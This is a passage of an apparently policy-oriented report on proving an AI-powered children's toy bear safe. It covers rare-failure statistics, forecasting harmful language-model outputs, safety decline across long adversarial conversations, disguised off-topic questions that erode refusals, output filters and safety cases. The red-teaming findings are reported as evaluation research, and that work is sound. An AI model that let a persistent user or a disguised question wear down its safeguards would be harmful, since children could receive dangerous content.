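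Finally, the result applies only to the version of the bear that the company tested. Littlewood and Strigini warned that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. Replacing a language model changes far more than a typical repair does. If the company's supplier releases a new model every three months, the company needs either 12 million clean conversations a year or a contract that keeps the old model in service. Each test also needs new conversations, because if the company has adjusted the bear to handle the old ones, a second run on them shows little about how it handles others.

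### Rare conversations with distressed children

The most serious conversations may also be among the rarest. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or one in 2,000, contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. These figures mostly describe teenagers and adults typing to a general chatbot. The rate at which 5-to-7-year-olds would tell a toy bear that someone is hurting them could be quite different.

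Suppose a child shows serious distress in one of every 2,000 conversations with the bear. A test of 3 million conversations would then include about 1,500 with a distressed child. If the bear handled them all well, the rule of three would give a bound of 3/1,500, or one failure per 500 such conversations. That is a much weaker assurance than one in a million, and it applies to the children who most need a good answer. Over a year, 100,000 bears would have 36,500 of these conversations, and a failure rate of one in 500 would reach the company's whole allowance of 73 serious failures.

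The company can fix much of this by testing these conversations separately. If it ran 30,000 of them without a failure, the bound would fall to one in 10,000, or about four failures a year. This takes only a hundredth as many conversations as the main test, but they are harder to obtain. Adults who write thousands of lines in the voice of a frightened six-year-old may repeat a few scripts, and the bear could respond well to all of those but badly to what an actual child would say.

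### Older limits on proof by testing

Engineers faced the difficulty of proving very low failure rates long before chatbots. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. They assumed that every input has the same small chance of causing a failure. For a target of one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission, they calculated that a single copy would have to run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

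The bear's target is far easier. If a conversation lasts ten minutes, one failure per million conversations is about six failures per million hours, which Butler and Finelli classed as moderate reliability. They were also less pessimistic about systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, even the one-in-a-billion target needs only about 1.3 years of testing.

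A chatbot fits this exception fairly well, because a computer can run many text conversations at once without waiting for a child to speak. If each takes two minutes and 1,000 run at the same time, 3 million conversations take 100 hours. Butler and Finelli cautioned that testers must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. That is certainly a problem when judging replies to a sad child. The length of the test also depends on how many failures are allowed. If a legislature allowed seven serious failures a year instead of 73, the company would need about 30 million clean conversations. No number of clean conversations would be enough if the legislature allowed no failures.

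The exception doesn't apply to driverless cars tested on real roads. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the zero-failure formula above, which treats every mile as an independent trial with the same chance of failure. It takes the human fatality rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as a known benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a fatality, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries and crashes are more common, so a few million miles could be enough if the cars had none.

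Waymo has since driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver, which is comparable to the 275 million, but it did so while running a taxi service. Similarly, 100,000 bears would hold 3 million conversations in their first 15 days in children's homes, but a regulator needs the evidence before deciding whether to allow them there.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated what a tester should expect after a long run without failures, assuming that failures arrive at a constant average rate and that the tester begins with no opinion about that rate. After a clean period of length t₀, the chance of getting through a further period t without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the chance of an equally long clean period is only 50%. For the bear, 3 million clean conversations would leave about a 4% chance that the next 73 million, a full year of use, would also be clean. Parents therefore shouldn't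 take a perfect test result as a prediction of a perfect year, but the test is still useful because the threshold permits some failures.

Someone with good independent reasons to trust the bear could draw a stronger conclusion, but Littlewood and Strigini showed that most of the confidence would have to come from those reasons rather than from the testing. A tester who runs a program for 1,000 hours without a failure can conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing only if they essentially believed this before starting.

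In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) told a congressional subcommittee that passing a road test doesn't prove that a person will drive safely, although society accepts it as a basis for a license. Accepting it is probably reasonable, because examiners have a century of experience with how people who can merge and park drive on other roads. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, so a short exam is much weaker evidence about a conversational product such as a talking bear.

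### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Newer methods try to get more information from each test, and most do so by using the randomness in a language model's replies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a question's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a harmful answer. A single reply shows only whether that answer was harmful, but the elicitation probability also shows how close a question came to producing a harmful one.

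Their method has four steps:

1. Testers collect a sample of questions, perhaps 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each one.
2. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line at this end of the scale.
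4. They extend the line to estimate the score of, for example, the worst question in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues checked these forecasts against larger sets of questions. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse fell within a factor of ten of the correct value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% did, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. This is impressive for forecasts based on only 1% of the questions, but a factor of ten matters a great deal when the result decides whether a product may be sold. A similar error in the bear's overall failure rate would be the difference between 73 and 730 serious failures a year.

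The method covers questions testers have not seen, as long as they come from the same source as the test questions. Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in users or topics. In the misuse experiments, another language model wrote all the questions from a fixed set of instructions. A forecast based on 7-year-olds asking about animals would therefore be of little use for predicting how the product responds to 5-year-olds talking about a violent parent. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or word, which a computer can calculate directly. A reply can miss a child's distress in many different wordings, so the company would have to generate many replies to each remark and grade them all.

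Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the computation needed for this repeated sampling. Their experiments also show how much a single reply per question can miss. They put 313 harmful questions to the model Llama-3.1-8B without trying to trick it. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when they took one reply to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they took 10,000 replies to each.

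To avoid generating 10,000 replies every time, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and corrected for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 and the copy gives it 1 time in 10. The copy produces it about 50 times in 500 attempts. Each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure, because the reply is a thousand times less likely in the original. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 attempts, which is the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. In real models the correction differs from reply to reply, but the calculation works the same way. Importance sampling gave estimates that matched those from ordinary sampling, using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

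Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each without changing their meaning. Harmless-looking rewordings shifted the risk by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. This should worry anyone who tests a toy with a fixed list of questions, because children will phrase the same question in ways that are not on the list.

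Estimates from 30% of the reworded questions predicted the worst risks in the remaining 70% quite well. The method can handle unseen wordings, but both groups came from the same 309 questions, so the result doesn't show that it works for new topics or a different population of users. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies, not conversations, and relied on an automatic grader that can make mistakes. They also needed access to the model's internal parameters, so a toy maker that rents its model would need the supplier's help to use the method.

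Neither technique removes the need for a broad sample. Repeated sampling is a good way to find out which questions are dangerous. But if the company can run 3 million test conversations and wants to know the bear's overall failure rate, it learns more from 3 million different conversations than from 300 conversations repeated 10,000 times each.

Both methods also give estimates, which can turn out too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calculate a mathematically guaranteed minimum for the probability of a harmful reply to one question. It treats the possible replies as a tree, in which each branch adds a word or part of a word and has a known probability. A program searches the branches that look most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. The true probability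 of harm must be at least this total, which leaves out any harmful replies the search missed.

The search can prove that a model is at least somewhat dangerous, but it can't prove that the model is safe, because the unexplored branches might contain much more harm. Nazeri and colleagues still used ordinary sampling for the upper bound. If n samples produce no failures, their upper bound is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. With α at 5%, this is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, because the formula splits the 5% between an upper and a lower bound.

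In one short experiment with a small Llama model, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies and gave an upper bound of 4.9% on the probability of one. The tree search proved a lower bound of about six in ten million. The true probability could lie anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of roughly 80,000. Both bounds apply only to a single fixed question, so they don't cover other topics or other wordings of the same question. A regulator could use the method to reject a product whose lower bound is already too high, but not to approve one.

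### What happens later in a conversation

A child can talk to the bear for an hour, and the bear's tenth reply may be less safe than its first. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured how the safety of three openly available models' replies changed over a conversation. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request about either medical advice or weapons. An automatic classifier labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

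In the short experiment, the researchers generated two alternatives at every step and followed all the resulting paths to the model's sixth reply. In the long one, they followed 2,500 single-path conversations for each model and request to the 51st reply. Depending on the model and request, 85–100% of first replies were safe. That share fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the 51st.

The simulated user's messages generally became safer over the long conversations, according to the classifier, while the model's replies became less safe, so more openly harmful requests alone can't explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions may make later ones more likely, but they didn't isolate the cause. They also didn't estimate how common such declines are, since they used two requests, a relentless artificial user and one grader. Few 5-year-olds will pursue medical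 advice through 50 exchanges, but many will repeatedly ask for the same forbidden thing.

For the bear, this mainly means that testers can't replace long conversations with a larger number of short ones. At an average of 20 replies each, 3 million conversations contain 60 million replies. Testing 60 million opening replies would give the grader as many replies to check, but it would miss the later ones, where these models did worst.

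If a company instead proves that each reply is safe and combines the results, the guarantee weakens as the conversation gets longer. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly this happens. If each turn has at least a 95% chance of being safe, whatever has happened before, the guarantee for ten turns is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and for 50 turns it is about 8%. To keep a 20-reply conversation within the company's one-in-a-million threshold this way, each reply could have no more than about a one-in-20-million chance of serious failure.

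Liu and colleagues improved on simple multiplication by grouping similar points in conversations into clusters. They estimated the chance that a conversation stays safe within a cluster and the chance that it stays safe when it moves to another, then used a program to combine these estimates along the worst possible path. To tighten the guarantee, they also estimated how likely a conversation is to keep a set share of its distance from unsafe territory from one turn to the next. They tested six models, starting from 150 harmful requests.

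The best guarantee, for GPT-4o, was a 55% chance of staying safe for five turns and 32% for ten. In the tests, GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn conversations and 62% of ten-turn ones under the harder of two kinds of adversarial pressure. These are worst-case figures for hostile users, so they don't predict how often the bear would fail an ordinary child. They do show how far such guarantees are from the company's threshold, which amounts to 99.9999%. The figures also depend on the grader. In a comparison on an older model, a keyword-based detector rated 66% of conversations safe and a neural classifier 70%.

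The guarantee is also limited to messages that differ from a reference message by a few characters, five in the main experiments. It doesn't cover new topics, new kinds of users, or many speech recognition errors. One toy's software turned "Hey Miko" into "CS GO", which takes at least six character changes. Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer could use such bounds to set a maximum conversation length. That may be their most practical use for a toy maker, since ending the bear's conversations after five turns is much easier than proving that it stays safe for fifty.

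## Narrowing what the product can say

Toy makers can reduce how much they need to test by ending every conversation after five turns or by limiting what the toy says. A toy can play fixed recordings, choose among prewritten lines, run a language model confined to one subject, or run an unrestricted model and filter its replies.

| Design | What stays unlimited | What a reviewer can check completely |
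|---|---|---|
| Fixed recordings | What the child says, which has no effect on the toy | Everything the toy can say |
| Pre-written lines | What the child says, and the conversations in which a line can come up | Every line, but not every use of it |
| Model confined to one subject | What the child says, and the wording of the replies | The instructions or training texts, but not the replies |
| Free model with a filter | What the child says, the model's drafts, and the replies that pass | The filter's written rules, and the stock line that replaces a blocked reply |

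### Recordings and scripts

*Now I have a brain* (Vlahos, 2015) reports that the first talking Barbie had a pull string that set off one of eight short phrases. A reviewer could hear them all in a minute, but could still misjudge them. In 1992, Mattel released a Barbie that said "Math class is tough", and the American Association of University Women called for a recall. Mattel apologized and deleted the line from the chip. This was a more complete repair than any possible for Kumma, because a doll without the recording cannot say the sentence.

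Hello Barbie had about 8,000 lines, which a reviewer spending ten seconds on each could finish in about 22 hours. The script filled more than 260 pages, according to TechRepublic's *Wi-Fi-enabled 'Hello Barbie' records conversations with kids*. Mattel's staff reviewed the dialogue closely. At a meeting Vlahos attended, they rejected the word "cockroach" and worried that a joke about bugs would encourage cruelty to insects.

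For each of the doll's questions, the writers listed words the software should listen for in the answer. If Barbie asked how the child was, "good" or "fine" led to a cheerful reply and "bad" to a sympathetic one. Each reply could lead to another question, so the script branched. The question about favorite music had nearly 200 expected answers. The limited script could cope with any answer because, when a child said something the writers had not predicted, the doll fell back on a stock phrase such as "Really? No way!" and, as Engadget's *Hello Barbie has some career advice for your child* (2015) described, steered back to a subject it had lines for.

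The makers planned to update the doll's replies after it went on sale, according to KUNC's *Hello, Barbie! What Do You Want To Talk About Today?* (2015), so a regulator would have to approve additions as well as the original script. But a reviewer can read a new line in seconds, while a new language model would require another test of 3 million conversations.

An approved line can still be the wrong answer for a particular child. In one of Mattel's test sessions, a 7-year-old named Tiara told the doll that her sister had helped with her project and then destroyed it. The doll replied, "Oh, yeah, tell me more!" and then asked whether Tiara had told her sister lately how cool she was. A reviewer would have had no reason to remove either line from the script.

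### Limiting outputs and limiting inputs

Instructions for lighting a match are dangerous for a 5-year-old in any conversation. A product that speaks only from a script can't give those instructions if the script doesn't contain them, no matter what the child asks, which words it mishears or how long the conversation lasts.

Limiting inputs gives no such assurance. A company can't control what a child says, so it would have to recognize forbidden remarks among an endless number of possible ones. Even if it caught them all, a model with unrestricted replies could still respond badly to a permitted remark. Kumma, for example, introduced sexual practices that the researcher had not mentioned.

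A script can't rule out replies like the ones Tiara heard, which are bad only in context. Reviewers could write down 20 serious things a child might say, such as that someone is hitting her, and check all 8,000 lines as answers to each. That would be 160,000 pairs, or about 440 hours of work at ten seconds a pair. But they would find that nearly every line is a bad answer to nearly every remark, so the software has to pick one of the few good ones, such as Hello Barbie's suggestion that a bullied child talk to a grown-up. The company can only estimate how often it does so from a sample of conversations. A company that uses a script therefore still needs statistical testing for missed distress, though mostly not for harmful content.

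A company today could have a language model choose among the prewritten lines. The model would probably have understood Tiara better than the keyword search did, and the product could still say only lines that a reviewer had read.

Scripts help less with the other hazards. A reviewer can cut a line that invites attachment, such as Hello Barbie's reassurance to a shy child that "you made friends with me right away", but can't tell from the script whether a child who talks to the doll every day will become dependent on it. A script doesn't protect recordings of a child either. Hello Barbie left the market because of privacy concerns, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis.

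### Keeping a language model to one subject

A child who loves dinosaurs will soon hear everything in a script about them. A language model that talks only about dinosaurs could answer many more questions, but nobody could read all its replies in advance.

*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes building such a model by training it on texts about a single subject. The paper concedes that the boundaries of a subject are often fuzzy. A conversation about dinosaurs, for example, can turn to extinction and then to death. A model trained this narrowly may also be much less capable than a general one, so a toy maker is more likely to take a general model and tell it to stay on the subject.

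*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow such instructions. It gave each model 21 jobs, such as answering a bank's customers or scheduling medical appointments, with written rules about what to answer and what to refuse. It then asked questions that belonged to the job and 3,351 factual questions that did not.

| Model | Off-topic questions refused | On-topic questions accepted |
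|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.6% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.9% | 99.9% |

Many models were far worse at refusing off-topic questions when the researchers disguised them as on-topic ones. Answering one disguised question could also make a model more likely to answer plain ones. As a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 (70B) normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53% immediately after it had answered a disguised one. Some other models still refused plain questions about as often as before.

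These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But even 99.9% leaves a lot of off-topic answers in a product that talks this much. Suppose a child makes an off-topic remark in one in ten conversations. The bears would hear 7.3 million such remarks a year and answer 7,300 of them. Most of the answers would be harmless, but if one in a hundred were a serious failure, they would use up the company's allowance of 73. The true number could be higher, because an exam question put to a bank's chatbot is easier to recognize as off-topic than a child's wandering remark.

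Results from 2026 show similar difficulties. "Talk only about dinosaurs" is a standing instruction, and *SEQUOR* (2026) found that models follow even one such instruction less accurately as a conversation grows longer. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) tested models as gates that decide whether a request is within a system's scope. One model accepted 92% of in-scope requests, but also 31% of out-of-scope ones. Two others accepted only 1.5% and 3% of out-of-scope requests, but rejected more than a third of in-scope ones. Giving the first model an explicit "out of scope" option reduced the share of out-of-scope requests it accepted to 19.5%, and it still accepted almost the same share of in-scope requests.

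### A mathematical limit on off-topic replies

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, describe a system that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It pairs a capable general model with a small "guide" model trained only on the permitted subject:

1. The general model drafts a reply to the user.
2. The guide, which never sees the user's message, calculates how probable that reply is as a piece of text about the subject.
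3. If the reply is much more probable under the general model than under the guide, the system rejects it and asks for another draft.
4. After T rejected drafts, the system declines to answer.

Take a reply y that is N tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word. Whatever the user says, the probability that the system gives this reply is at most

2^(kN) × T × G(y)

Here G(y) is the guide's probability for the reply, and k sets how large a gap between the two models the system tolerates. The user's message does not appear in the formula, so no message can raise the limit. Suppose k and T are both 1, and the guide assigns a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to a particular 20-token explanation of how to light a match. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, the system would give that explanation at most about once in 100 trillion replies.

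The guarantee covers each exact wording separately, and there are a vast number of ways to explain how to light a match. To limit the chance that the product gives any such explanation, the company would have to add up the limits for every wording, and nobody can list them all. Emde and colleagues instead checked their limit against a finite sample of off-topic texts, so the result depends partly on how well that sample represents other off-topic texts.

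Stricter limits also block more good answers. In a test on medical questions, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% when the system had to keep the probability of every sampled off-topic reply below one in 100,000, and to 47.7% when the limit was one in 10 billion.

A reply can also fit the product's topic but be wrong for the question. In an example from Emde and colleagues, "Once a year" is a good answer when someone asks a tax chatbot how often to file a tax report. If someone asks how often to shower, the system might accept the same reply, because the guide isn't given the question. Training the general model to repeat the subject in its answer would help, since the guide could then reject a sentence about showers.

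### Filtering a free model

The loosest design lets a general model draft anything and uses a filter to block the bad replies. If the bear's model would produce 100 serious failures per million conversations without a filter, the filter has to catch 99% of them to meet the company's threshold. The company can estimate the filter's catch rate from a sample, but the failures that get through are the ones the filter can't recognize. If the company grades its test with an AI model similar to the filter, the grader may miss the same failures, and the bear could pass despite them.

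Filters can also look at the conversation as a whole. *Don't Shoot The Breeze* (2026) proposes checking whether each new sentence, from the customer or the chatbot, fits the conversation so far, and steering the conversation back or ending it if it doesn't. This should catch a customer who asks for a pizza in the middle of a discussion about refunds. But a child is more likely to drift from dinosaurs to volcanoes, then to fire and matches, and the check may miss this because each remark follows naturally from the one before.

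### What "cannot" means in the exemptions

Legislators have already defined limited chatbots in law, or tried to. California's statute, as GovBuddy reproduces it, exempts a video game bot that can reply only about the game and "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or maintain a dialogue on unrelated topics. The exemption wouldn't cover a talking teddy bear, because the statute defines a video game as something played on a screen, but it shows how a legislature might describe a product limited enough to sell.

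If "cannot" means that no input could lead the bot to a forbidden topic, the maker of a scripted product can prove it, but the maker of a product built on a general model almost certainly can't. If it means that the maker has instructed the model to avoid the topic, any toy with guardrails could qualify, including one as unreliable as Kumma. A court could choose a meaning in between, such as that the bot discusses the topic only very rarely. But then somebody has to set a maximum rate and test a representative sample of conversations, which the exemption seemed to make unnecessary.

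Makers that use a general model can still prove that a toy is unable to do certain things, provided the limits come from the software around the model and don't depend on what words mean. An engineer can confirm by inspecting that software that the toy ends every conversation after five turns, or that it sends the model only the child's latest sentence. Such limits could help to show that the toy cannot "maintain a dialogue" on another topic, even if it might give a single off-topic answer.

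A bot that cannot discuss self-harm cannot help a child who brings it up. If telling the child to find an adult counts as discussing the topic, the exemption favors bots that change the subject.

The U.S. Senate's *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026*, the proposed substitute text of S. 5171, handles this better because it excludes outputs designed to refer users to professionals or emergency services. Unlike California's law, it also excludes scripted outputs. Hello Barbie adapted its answers to the child and could bring up something the child had told it weeks earlier, so a court might well find that it was a companion chatbot under California law. Yet pediatricians assured legislators that the California bill spared ordinary interactive toys.

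The Senate text excludes an educational product that works within a closed, curriculum-bound domain and is "not capable of" open-ended conversation outside it, which raises the same question as California's "cannot". It also excludes outputs "limited to contextualized replies" without defining the phrase, although nearly every chatbot's replies depend on their context. A loose exclusion would do limited damage in S. 5171, which would only order a study and an action plan, but in a ban the same words would determine which toys could be sold.

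### An operational design domain for conversation

Rules for driverless cars also use the language of incapacity, but they require disclosure and testing as well. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, finalized in April 2026, requires a manufacturer to state this domain and certify that its cars are "designed to be incapable" of driving themselves outside it. The manufacturer must also list conditions the cars can't handle reliably and describe how the cars respond to them, for example by handing control to a driver or stopping in a safe place. For most vehicles, it must also complete at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the domain.

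The maker of a talking bear could write a similar document. It might limit the bear to English-speaking children aged 5 to 7, to ten-minute conversations, and to animals, stories and games. The time limit is easy to enforce with a clock. The age limit is harder to enforce because siblings share toys, and the topic limit is harder still. A car can check its position against a map that does not depend on how well it drives. No equivalent exists for conversation topics, so the bear would need another language model, or something like one, to judge when it had left its permitted topics, and that model can also make mistakes.

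The bear also needs a safe way to respond when a conversation leaves its permitted topics, just as the car needs to be able to pull over. If a child asks about volcanoes, the bear can say that it only knows about animals. But if a child says that someone is hurting her, a polite refusal could be a serious failure. The maker should therefore treat distress as part of the bear's domain, whatever the list of topics, and test how the bear responds to it. Like the car manufacturer, the maker would have to show how its product behaves at the limits of its domain as well as within them.

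### What children lose

Every limit on what the product can say takes something away from children, though perhaps less than adults expect. The girls in Mattel's test sessions told the company's researcher that Hello Barbie was fun and a good listener, and they usually didn't seem to notice when a conversation went wrong. This suggests that a script can entertain a 7-year-old for 20 minutes, but the evidence is weak because Mattel was testing its own product.

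Children lose more from these limits when they ask their own questions. In *Communications of the ACM*, Mone describes a talking dinosaur that could suggest a child ask again later when it had no answer. Its makers recorded such questions and wrote answers to the common ones. A child with an unusual question might never get an answer, whereas a general model would answer at once, though perhaps wrongly.

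A scripted toy also doesn't give a child the freedom that an ordinary doll does. In Wellesley College's *Professor Tracy Gleason Spoke With The New York Times Magazine*, Gleason, a psychologist, argues that a Barbie with a distinct personality can no longer be whatever a child wants her to be. That objection applies to any toy whose maker has chosen its character, including one that runs an unscripted model. Replacing the model with a script would reduce the risk of harmful content, but it would also remove most of the educational benefit a maker might cite to justify the remaining risk.

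## Safety cases: a structured argument in place of exhaustive testing

The company behind the talking bear could now have a test of 3 million conversations, a clock that ends every conversation after ten minutes, and a filter with a measured catch rate. None of these alone shows that the bear is safe enough to sell. The company could combine them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

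### From nuclear reactors to oil platforms

The practice began in Britain's nuclear industry. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) traces its roots to the 1950s, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965. The offshore oil industry followed after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator. Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992.

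Safety cases make the operator responsible for arguing that its installation is safe. Under prescriptive rules, the regulator decides details such as how thick a firewall must be, and an operator can follow every rule and still miss a danger peculiar to its own installation. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to find the dangers of its installation, explain how it controls them, and persuade the regulator. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), leaves the format to the operator. When operators rely on expert judgment because evidence is thin, ONR wants them to "assume it's unsafe until proven safe", which is also the assumption behind a ban that ends only on a finding of safety.

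### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a **top claim**, the statement that its author wants to establish. One of ONR's examples is that it is safe to restart a reactor with its graphite in its current condition and run it at normal power for a stated number of years. The **context** is the conditions under which the claim should hold, here including normal power and the stated number of years. "Safe" and "current condition" are too vague to check, so the author divides the top claim into more precise **sub-claims** that together mean the same thing. **Evidence** is the test result, measurement or document that establishes a sub-claim. The **argument** explains why the evidence supports each sub-claim and why the sub-claims together amount to the top claim.

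It is easy to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose the bear's company writes "The bear does not explain how to light matches" and attaches a report of 3 million clean test conversations. The reader still has to work out whether those conversations resemble a child's, whether the grader would have noticed a failure, and whether the bear in the shops runs the model that was tested. Feakins and colleagues found a similar gap in a published AI safety case, which placed evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattack.

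A **defeater** is a reason to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. A transcript in which the bear explains how to light a match directly contradicts the claim. Finding that the grader misses a fifth of failures weakens the evidence, and finding that adults played all the children in the tests weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. Authors list the defeaters they know of, answer those they can, and mark the rest as open.

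*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters in a worked safety case for AI agents at a company named RobotCorp. One is that two claims rest on the same indirect method of evaluation instead of independent ones. Another is that working with the agents may change employees' behavior unpredictably. The paper rates that one as high and says no further evidence or better argument can resolve it. It doesn't treat an open defeater as proof that the safety case fails, partly because the case relies on several safeguards. This is reasonable as long as someone other than the safety case's author decides which open defeaters are tolerable.

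Authors often draw the argument as a diagram. In goal structuring notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, rectangles hold the claims, parallelograms hold the reasoning that divides them into smaller claims, and circles hold the evidence. A reader can quickly spot a claim with nothing underneath it, but still has to read the evidence to judge its quality. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which proposes using language models to help with this review, describes it as still mostly manual.

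It is hard to judge how much confidence a whole safety case deserves. Suppose each of five sub-claims has a 95% chance of being true. If the doubts about them are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If all the doubt comes from one shared assumption, the chance is still 95%. But nobody can measure the inputs, such as the chance that a list of hazards is complete. A NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' proponents usually offered one example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. A regulator should therefore be suspicious of a safety case that states its overall confidence as a figure such as 92%.

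### Safety cases for AI

In 2024, Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research program on them that year. Its researchers have since drafted example arguments of two main kinds. In an inability argument, the developer uses tests to show that a model lacks the skill to cause a certain harm, such as a serious cyberattack. In a control argument, the developer argues that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the skill and tried to use it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their safety policies.

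Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think work on AI safety cases has adopted the name but too little of the method. Engineers traditionally start a safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Much of the AI work instead starts once a model is finished and considers only whether tests have found anything wrong with it. They give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and not just because the planes didn't crash in tests. The criticism applies strongly to a toy maker that rents its model, since it had no part in the decisions made during the model's development and may know little about them.

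*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the parts of an AI safety case into types. The examples below apply its types of claim and argument to the bear.

| Part | Type | Example for the bear |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Assertion-based | It is at least as safe as a chatbot on the family tablet |
| Claim | Constrained | It is safe for children aged 5 to 7 in ten-minute conversations |
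| Claim | Capability-limited | It can't search the web |
| Argument | Demonstrative | Several layers of protection each pass their own tests |
| Argument | Comparative | It fails no more often than the tablet chatbot |
| Argument | Risk-based | Its estimated failure rate is below one in a million |
| Argument | Causal | Engineers found out why it explained matches and removed the cause |
| Argument | Capability-oriented | The software around the model blocks access to the web |
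| Argument | Normative | It meets a recognized standard |

They also list seven kinds of evidence: tests and user studies, comparisons with other systems, risk models, expert judgment, mathematical proofs, records from real use, and studies of a model's internal workings. A safety case normally combines several of these.

Their template joins a claim to a suitable argument and the evidence it needs. The author must also state any threshold or comparator, the standard the evidence must meet, and the changes that would require a new check. These requirements respond to gaps in the 112 studies. Many claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without saying how safe the baseline was. Many did not say how independent or recent their evidence was, and at most 10% linked their claims to monitoring after release.

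Lee and colleagues tried the template on a government system for evaluating companies' bids for contracts. GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers, and the team compared this pair with a pair of humans on 200 synthetic bids. The two humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and the human and the AI 2.8%. They concluded that the government could safely adopt the system. But if these figures are shares of the 200 bids, they differ by less than half a bid. Consistency is also a limited measure of safety, because two reviewers can agree on a bad decision. The template did make the comparator and the measure explicit, so readers can challenge them.

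Lee and colleagues only sketch how the pieces of a safety case might fit together for a conversational agent. Most AI safety cases concern catastrophic risks, and nobody seems to have published a full one for the everyday harms of a chatbot that families can buy.

### A partial safety case for the talking bear

The top claim is the company's earlier promise that the product will have no more than one serious failure per million conversations and be at least as safe as a tablet chatbot. The context includes use at home by children aged 5 to 7, a named version of the model, a ten-minute limit on conversations, a list of permitted topics, and an agreed list of serious failures. The company could divide the claim into five sub-claims.

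| Sub-claim | Best available evidence | Strongest defeater | Can the company complete it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has identified the hazards | Tests of earlier toys, advice from child psychologists | Some harms may take years to appear | No |
| The design controls each hazard | Inspection of the time limit, tests of the filter | Nobody has shown which designs prevent emotional dependence | For some hazards |
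| Serious failures are rarer than one in a million | Millions of clean test conversations | The test may not resemble real use | Not without data from children |
| The company detects and corrects failures | FoloToy's repair of Kumma | The worst failures may never come to its attention | In part |
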